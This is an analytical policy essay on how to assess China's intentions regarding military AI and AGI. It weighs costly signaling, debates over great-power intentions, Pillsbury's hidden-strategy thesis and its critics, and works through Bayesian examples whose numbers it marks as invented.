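Most of China's promises about military AI have required it to give up little, and outsiders can check few of them. Some analysts therefore disregard these promises and look for a hidden strategy. Others object that if peaceful statements never count as evidence, no government could ever show that it was peaceful. This dispute over evidence causes much of the disagreement about an AI-armed China.

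### What makes a signal believable

Scholars of international relations put most weight on costly signals, acts so burdensome that a state with other intentions would avoid them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to send them. Leaders can sink costs by committing resources up front, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that their citizens would punish them for abandoning.

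An expensive act can reveal little about China's intentions. A cautious China and an ambitious one might both want an aircraft carrier, and it would cost them the same. Outsiders would learn much more if China disbanded its army's amphibious brigades, because it would lose the means to invade Taiwan, which would matter little to it unless it planned to invade.

Chinese leaders can commit themselves more easily to a threat than to a promise of restraint. Xi has so often said Taiwan must join China that dropping the goal would embarrass him before a nationalist public. Few Chinese citizens would punish him for breaking a promise of restraint made to foreigners. Beijing's threats may therefore be more believable than its reassurances, even if both are sincere.

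Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds instalment costs, which a state keeps paying over time, and reducible costs, which it can partly recover later. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Hosting foreign inspectors at China's largest data centres year after year would be an instalment cost. It would be a fairly strong signal if the inspectors could tell what the computers were doing, but it is doubtful that they could.

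AI also makes reassurance harder because a government could close a military AI project, keep a copy of the software and start again within days, whereas a navy that scrapped its landing ships would need years to replace them. Limits on ships, missiles and bases would probably be better evidence of what China meant to do with AGI than any promise about AGI itself.

### Can anyone know a great power's intentions?

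Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that no great power can be confident that another is peaceful. Only a few people know a government's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Outsiders have to infer the plans from the state's characteristics or behavior, and Rosato thinks both methods fail.

The Belfer Center's summary for policymakers, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, argues that knowing a state's goals isn't enough to predict its behavior, because a state that wants only safety may decide to get it by eliminating a rival. Weapons are also a poor guide, it argues, because great powers need a mix of them for many purposes. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments tried and failed to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Governments also have reasons to mislead, in its account. An aggressor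 may act friendly to catch others off guard, and a peaceful state may act tough to deter an attack.

Future intentions are even harder to know than current ones, because new leaders may take over or current leaders may change their minds. Rosato lists technological innovation as one thing that could change their minds. So even complete access to Xi's private papers in 2026 might reveal little about what he or a successor would do with AGI.

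Governments rarely need certainty about each other's intentions, though Rosato is right that they can't have it. British submarines could destroy dozens of American cities, and the United States can't be certain that no future British government would order it, yet it doesn't arm against Britain. In a 2021 book, Rosato finds mistrust even between supposed friends, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement around 1900. But countries can mistrust each other enough to bargain hard without preparing for war, and the difference between those levels of mistrust is what matters for China.

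Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have both argued that costly actions can reveal a state's motives. They were among four scholars who answered Rosato in the exchange *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). The useful question is how far a given piece of evidence should change an estimate of China's intentions, and that can be answered even though nobody can read Xi's mind.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies relied on

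The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments have judged their adversaries. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She examined British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

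Political leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on personal impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that he had seen "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Hitler broke his word by invading what was left of Czechoslovakia.

Actions that involved serious risk or sacrifice often failed to settle arguments about a country's intentions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still thought it was expansionist after its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made major concessions. Reagan did change his mind, largely because Gorbachev impressed him in private meetings.

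Intelligence agencies instead counted weapons to infer intentions. The British chiefs of staff inferred Germany's plans from how fast it was rearming, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then using those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

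Yarhi-Milo did not try to judge which observers were right, and three cases of democracies assessing dictatorships are a small sample. The British chiefs of staff also left most political intelligence to the Foreign Office, which helps explain why they concentrated on weapons. But American assessments of China show a similar pattern. Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026, and his view of Chinese promises about AI may depend heavily on his impressions from those meetings. In its annual report, the Pentagon infers much of what China wants from the country's ships and missiles.

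Both habits would work badly for advanced AI. A good impression of Xi doesn't help analysts predict what his successor would do. Analysts also can't count the military uses of a piece of software the way they can photograph a missile silo, so they may rely on whatever they already believed.

### The hidden-strategy reading

Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, urged Washington to help China for decades before deciding that Beijing had deceived him. In *Top US Analyst*, an excerpt from his 2015 book *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, he says Chinese hawks have advised the country's leaders since Mao to avenge a century of humiliation. He writes that the hawks aim to replace the United States as the world's economic, military and political leader by 2049, and that the party has followed their plan since its first dealings with Washington.

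Some of Pillsbury's evidence comes from a study of Chinese deception that he did for the Defense Department and the CIA in the late 1990s, and some comes from his own contact with Chinese scholars. In 1996 Chinese scholars told his delegation that China was in danger of collapse, and he later learned that other American visitors had heard the same message on supposedly exclusive trips. Between 2012 and 2014, scholars he had known for decades began to say openly that a Chinese-led world order was coming. He took this as an admission that they had misled him.

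The Chinese scholars may have changed their minds. The Soviet Union had collapsed five years before the 1996 visit, so they had good reason to worry about their own country. By 2012 China's economy was about ten times as large as in 1996. The party was certainly managing what visitors heard when it told every delegation the same story, but that doesn't show what it was hiding.

Pillsbury also finds hidden meanings in Chinese phrases. Deng Xiaoping's foreign policy advice, *tao guang yang hui*, literally means something like "hide brightness, nourish obscurity", and English writers often shorten it to "hide and bide". According to *War of words*, a South China Morning Post article, Pillsbury thinks it really meant "prepare for revenge". He also thinks that when Premier Zhou Enlai called America the *ba* in a meeting with President Nixon, Chinese translators concealed the hostility by translating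 the word as "leader" instead of "hegemon" or "tyrant".

The phrase about hiding brightness is advice to conceal, but it doesn't specify what a stronger China would do. Rosato treats it as a description of how every state behaves. The *ba* example is weaker, because Beijing expressed its view of hegemons publicly. When Nixon visited in 1972, the two governments published a communiqué in which both rejected "hegemony" in Asia and the Pacific, and the Chinese text used a word built on *ba*.

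Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, published the best-known scholarly criticism of Pillsbury's method in the journal *Survival* in 2019. He argued that the Chinese texts cited in Pillsbury's book often don't support its claims. Johnston does not think Chinese strategic thought is peaceful, however. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), a study of ancient Chinese military classics and Ming dynasty policy towards the Mongols, he found a preference for offensive force when the balance of power allowed it. That finding gives reason to doubt that a stronger China would relax, though the Ming dynasty fell in 1644 and modern leaders face very different risks.

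Other reviewers were divided. Arthur Waldron, a historian of China, called the book "by and large accurate" in the Naval War College Review (Waldron (2015), *The Hundred-Year Marathon*). Jude Blanchette called it "a very bad book" in China Focus' *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World*. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon* objects that Pillsbury answers doubts about his use of history by appealing to classified sources, which readers can't check. Peter Mattis complained in War on the Rocks of "vague evidence" and "sloppy use of evidence". Mattis believes the party has had global ambitions from the start, so a softer view of China doesn't explain his complaint.

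China could have an ambitious strategy without hiding it. Doshi builds his case mainly on authoritative party texts. Steve Tsang argues in the Taipei Times (2026) that "Xi Jinping Thought", the party's published ideology, guides China's global strategy. If they are right, Pillsbury's conclusion could be roughly correct even though his evidence for a secret plan is poor.

### Believing only the hostile statements

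If an analyst dismisses China's promise never to seek hegemony as propaganda but treats a Chinese colonel's threat as evidence of its real intentions, the analyst will find China hostile whatever Chinese officials say. Counting only the hostile statements is selection bias, and it can make a weak case look overwhelming.

*Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two PLA colonels, discusses how a weaker country could fight a technologically superior one. Pillsbury cited it as an example of Chinese plans for attacking the United States, including by terrorism, and one English edition carried the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*. One of the colonels, Qiao Liang, has called that subtitle absurd and denied advocating terrorism. Readers who believe the subtitle and dismiss his denial are trusting the publisher over the author. Qiao has an obvious interest in denying it, but a book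 by two colonels would be weak evidence of national policy even if his denial were false.

The usual argument is that official language would look the same whether China was peaceful or hostile, so analysts lose almost nothing by ignoring it. This is largely correct about peaceful statements, but hostile ones aren't necessarily reliable either. A government may threaten others to deter them or to please its own public, and a China that was hiding its ambitions well would make fewer hostile statements.

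The way analysts search for hostile statements can also mislead them. If one article in a thousand in a peaceful country's newspapers called for confronting a rival, someone who searched 10,000 articles would find about ten. Those ten would look alarming if quoted together, but they would be evidence of a hostile strategy only if such articles were more common than in other countries or were becoming more common.

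### An illustrative calculation

Probability gives a way to treat peaceful and hostile evidence by the same rule. All the numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% belief that China is ambitious, meaning that it seeks military dominance in East Asia, and a 70% belief that its aims are limited. China then makes a peaceful statement. The analyst would expect that statement 90% of the time from an ambitious China and 95% of the time from a limited one. The new probability that China is ambitious is:

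(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.935 ≈ 29%

The statement has barely changed anything. Now suppose that China instead does something that the analyst would expect 80% of the time from an ambitious China and 40% of the time from a limited one, such as building a military airfield on a disputed reef. Starting again from 30%:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

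The act counts for more because an ambitious China is twice as likely to take it as a limited one, not because it is hostile. By the same rule, a concession that a limited China was twice as likely to make would lower the estimate.

People who agree on all of this can still end up far apart if they begin with different beliefs:

| Starting belief that China is ambitious | After the peaceful statement | After the act |
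|---|---|---|
| 10% | Just under 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 29% | 46% |
| 70% | 69% | 82% |

Analysts may also disagree about how much evidence the airfield provides. Someone who thinks China is only enforcing old claims might put the chance of it building the airfield at 80% whether or not it has a hidden strategy. On those estimates, the airfield isn't evidence for either view. The "defensive aggressor" reading of China's conduct at sea differs from the more alarmed reading in roughly this way.

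Analysts can easily count the same evidence several times. Treating five clashes at one reef as five separate acts of this kind would raise the estimate from 30% to 93%. If all five followed from a single decision to enforce one old claim, they should count as little more than one act, and the estimate should stay near 46%.

The same arithmetic applies to Pillsbury's missing document. He says there is almost certainly no written master plan, because Chinese leaders know the strategy so well that they need not risk exposure by writing it down. That could be true, but then the lack of a document can't also support his theory. Suppose a search had a 40% chance of finding such a plan in an ambitious China and a 5% chance of finding something that looked like one in a limited China. Finding nothing should then lower the estimated probability of an ambitious China from 30% to 21%. If an ambitious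 China would never write the plan down, finding nothing should leave the estimate about where it was and could not reasonably raise it.

### Restraint without a choice

These calculations address what China wants now, but forecasts about AGI depend on what China would do if its present constraints disappeared. Most of the evidence comes from a period when those constraints were in place.

Yarhi-Milo's categories help show why a state's hidden strategy is so difficult to identify. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power. An opportunistic state would like more power but won't pursue it when heavy losses look likely. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position. As long as American forces make a war in Asia very dangerous, an opportunistic China and a status quo China would behave in much the same way.

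Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst gives China a 50% chance of being a status quo power, 30% of being opportunistic and 20% of being expansionist. Under strong constraints, each of the first two types would have a 95% chance of going a decade without a major war of conquest, and an expansionist China would have a 40% chance. The last column of the table gives the chance that China would seek dominance once doing so became easy and safe, assuming that both opportunistic and expansionist states would seek it.

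| Evidence | Status quo | Opportunistic | Expansionist | Would seek dominance if it were cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| One restrained decade | 57% | 34% | 10% | 43% |
| Four restrained decades | 62% | 37% | 1% | 38% |

China's four decades of restraint nearly rule out that it is expansionist, but they leave a 38% chance that it would seek dominance if the constraints on it vanished. Even a thousand more years of restraint could not bring that chance below 37.5%, because a China that would seek dominance without the constraints and a China that would not would both show restraint while war is dangerous.

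Better evidence would come from cases where China could have taken territory at little risk. It took only a small part of the land it disputed with Tajikistan, and it never used force against Burma or Kazakhstan. An opportunistic China would have been less likely to be so generous. But aggression would still have carried risks, because China wanted its neighbours' help against separatists and Russia had interests in Central Asia. At sea, China has put heavy pressure on the much weaker Philippines while avoiding gunfire. The evidence from weak neighbours is therefore mixed, and none of it involves territory as valuable as Taiwan.

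Such forecasts are hard to check afterwards. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, points out that if a general gives a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, the judgement may have been bad or the general may have been unlucky. The standard solution is to score many judgements together, but China will acquire AGI only once. Forecasters could be scored on smaller questions, such as whether China will fire on a Philippine ship within a year. A good record there would show skill at predicting a constrained China, and that skill might not carry over to a China with AGI.

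### Warnings about a Chinese lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the bleakest warnings, which Panickssery quotes: "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, and that a lead of a year or two could then be militarily decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

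His forecast depends mostly on that claim about technology. If a short lead let its holder disarm everyone else, even a modest chance that Xi would use it might justify great alarm. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, China could not subdue the United States however ambitious Xi was. Aschenbrenner also assumes that a dictator with such power would use it against free countries. China's repression at home gives some reason to fear this, but its foreign policy record provides little evidence for it.

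Amodei's warning has a different basis. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that AI could free autocrats from their dependence on human subordinates. This argument is mainly about repression at home.

The argument supports a forecast of conquest only with a further premise. One possible premise is that human reluctance also limits foreign wars. Many Chinese soldiers are their parents' only child, and heavy losses in an invasion of Taiwan could turn their families against the party. An army made up largely of drones would lower that risk. The premise is plausible, but other restraints would remain, because the United States could still sink the ships carrying the drones and cut off China's trade.

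### The case that China is not aggressive

Panickssery answers the warnings with China's record, citing its few foreign commitments and modest military spending. Panickssery also argues that China has never attacked a country it did not border, has almost no history of backing coups abroad, and has promised unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons first. Only 0.1% of China's residents were born abroad, compared with 15% in the United States.

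This argument relies largely on culture. Panickssery quotes Henry Kissinger's view that American exceptionalism is missionary, because it obliges the United States to spread its values, while China's is cultural and does not seek converts. If Chinese leaders do not want to remake other countries, having AGI would not make them want to.

Some of the history is wrong, however. In the early fifteenth century the Chinese admiral Zheng He fought a king in Sri Lanka and carried him off to China. In the 1960s and 1970s Mao's government armed and trained communist rebels in Burma and supported others in Thailand and Malaya, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China has never covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. China largely stopped exporting revolution under Deng, which shows that its attitude to remaking its neighbours can change within a generation. Because this happened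 before China became rich, the history doesn't show that wealth makes it aggressive.

The point about borders also proves less than it seems to, because a country that attacked only its neighbours could still conquer a continent, one border at a time. Immigration figures are weak evidence of whether a country will go to war, since Japan had few immigrants when it invaded China in the 1930s.

Even if China's record of restraint were perfect, the argument would still have to assume that the restraint came from China's character and not from its weakness. Panickssery recognises this and offers as a counterexample the United States, which seemed harmless in 1895. Three years later it defeated Spain, took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico, and annexed Hawaii.

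The comparison is a good warning, but the United States was already assertive close to home. It had taken about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and fought Native American nations across the continent. In July 1895 its secretary of state, Richard Olney, told Britain that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". An attentive European could have guessed that it might become assertive further away once it had a navy. China's pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines is a similar reason for concern, but its generous land-border settlements have no close American parallel.

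### If one state had superintelligence alone

One reader of Panickssery's essay expects China to use a monopoly on superintelligence to take over the world, but this argument doesn't depend on any claim about China's character. The general argument is that any state would do the same if it could conquer the world easily, with few resources and near-certain success.

The premise is that states hold back mainly because aggression brings heavy losses and its outcome is uncertain. America's restraint during its nuclear monopoly is consistent with this, because a war with the Soviet Union would still have been destructive and risky. But states sometimes pass up fairly easy gains, as the United States has with Canada, and leaders may not want to govern billions of resentful foreigners even if an AI could manage the details.

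A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If only one state had superintelligence, it would have a strong reason to stop others from building their own, since a rival's system might one day threaten it. To do that, it would have to inspect or control laboratories and chip factories around the world, by force if governments refused. Even a status quo power might do this and regard it as self-defence, but to everyone else it would look a lot like worldwide dominance.

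How worrying this is depends on whether a monopoly is likely. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones in late 2026, so the United States seems more likely than China to hold a monopoly of any length.

### Applying the same reasoning to the United States

People worried about China wrote most of these arguments, but few of the premises are specific to China. Rosato applies his argument to both countries, because Washington's plans are as private as Beijing's and either government may change its mind. A Chinese analyst could also use Pillsbury's method on American texts, dismissing every assurance that the United States doesn't want to contain China and collecting the threats.

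A Chinese analyst could find American calls for military superiority in public documents. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the American government said its forces would be strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from trying to surpass or equal American power. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" over its adversaries, while offering to share the benefits with countries that cooperated. A similar proposal from the head of a leading Chinese AI company would alarm Washington. Amodei intends the superiority to protect democracy, but Chinese leaders have to judge that intention from outside, and Americans face the same problem when they judge China's intentions.

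Amodei's point about obedience also applies in both countries. American courts and elections restrain a president partly because officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. If AI systems replaced many of them and obeyed whoever was in charge, this restraint would weaken. The United States would still have opposition parties, a free press and regular changes of leader, which make it harder for one person to keep such power. These safeguards protect foreigners less reliably, since American voters have often supported wars abroad.

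A fair comparison should include other differences between the two countries. Most American bases are in countries whose governments want them there, and the United States does not claim any territory held by China. But it has fought many more wars than China since 1979, most of them far from home. To argue that China would use a decisive lead and the United States would not, an analyst needs evidence of how each behaves when nobody can stop it. There is a little evidence for the United States from the years after 1945 and after the Soviet collapse, when it showed restraint towards great powers but repeatedly fought wars against weaker states. China has not been in that position in modern times.
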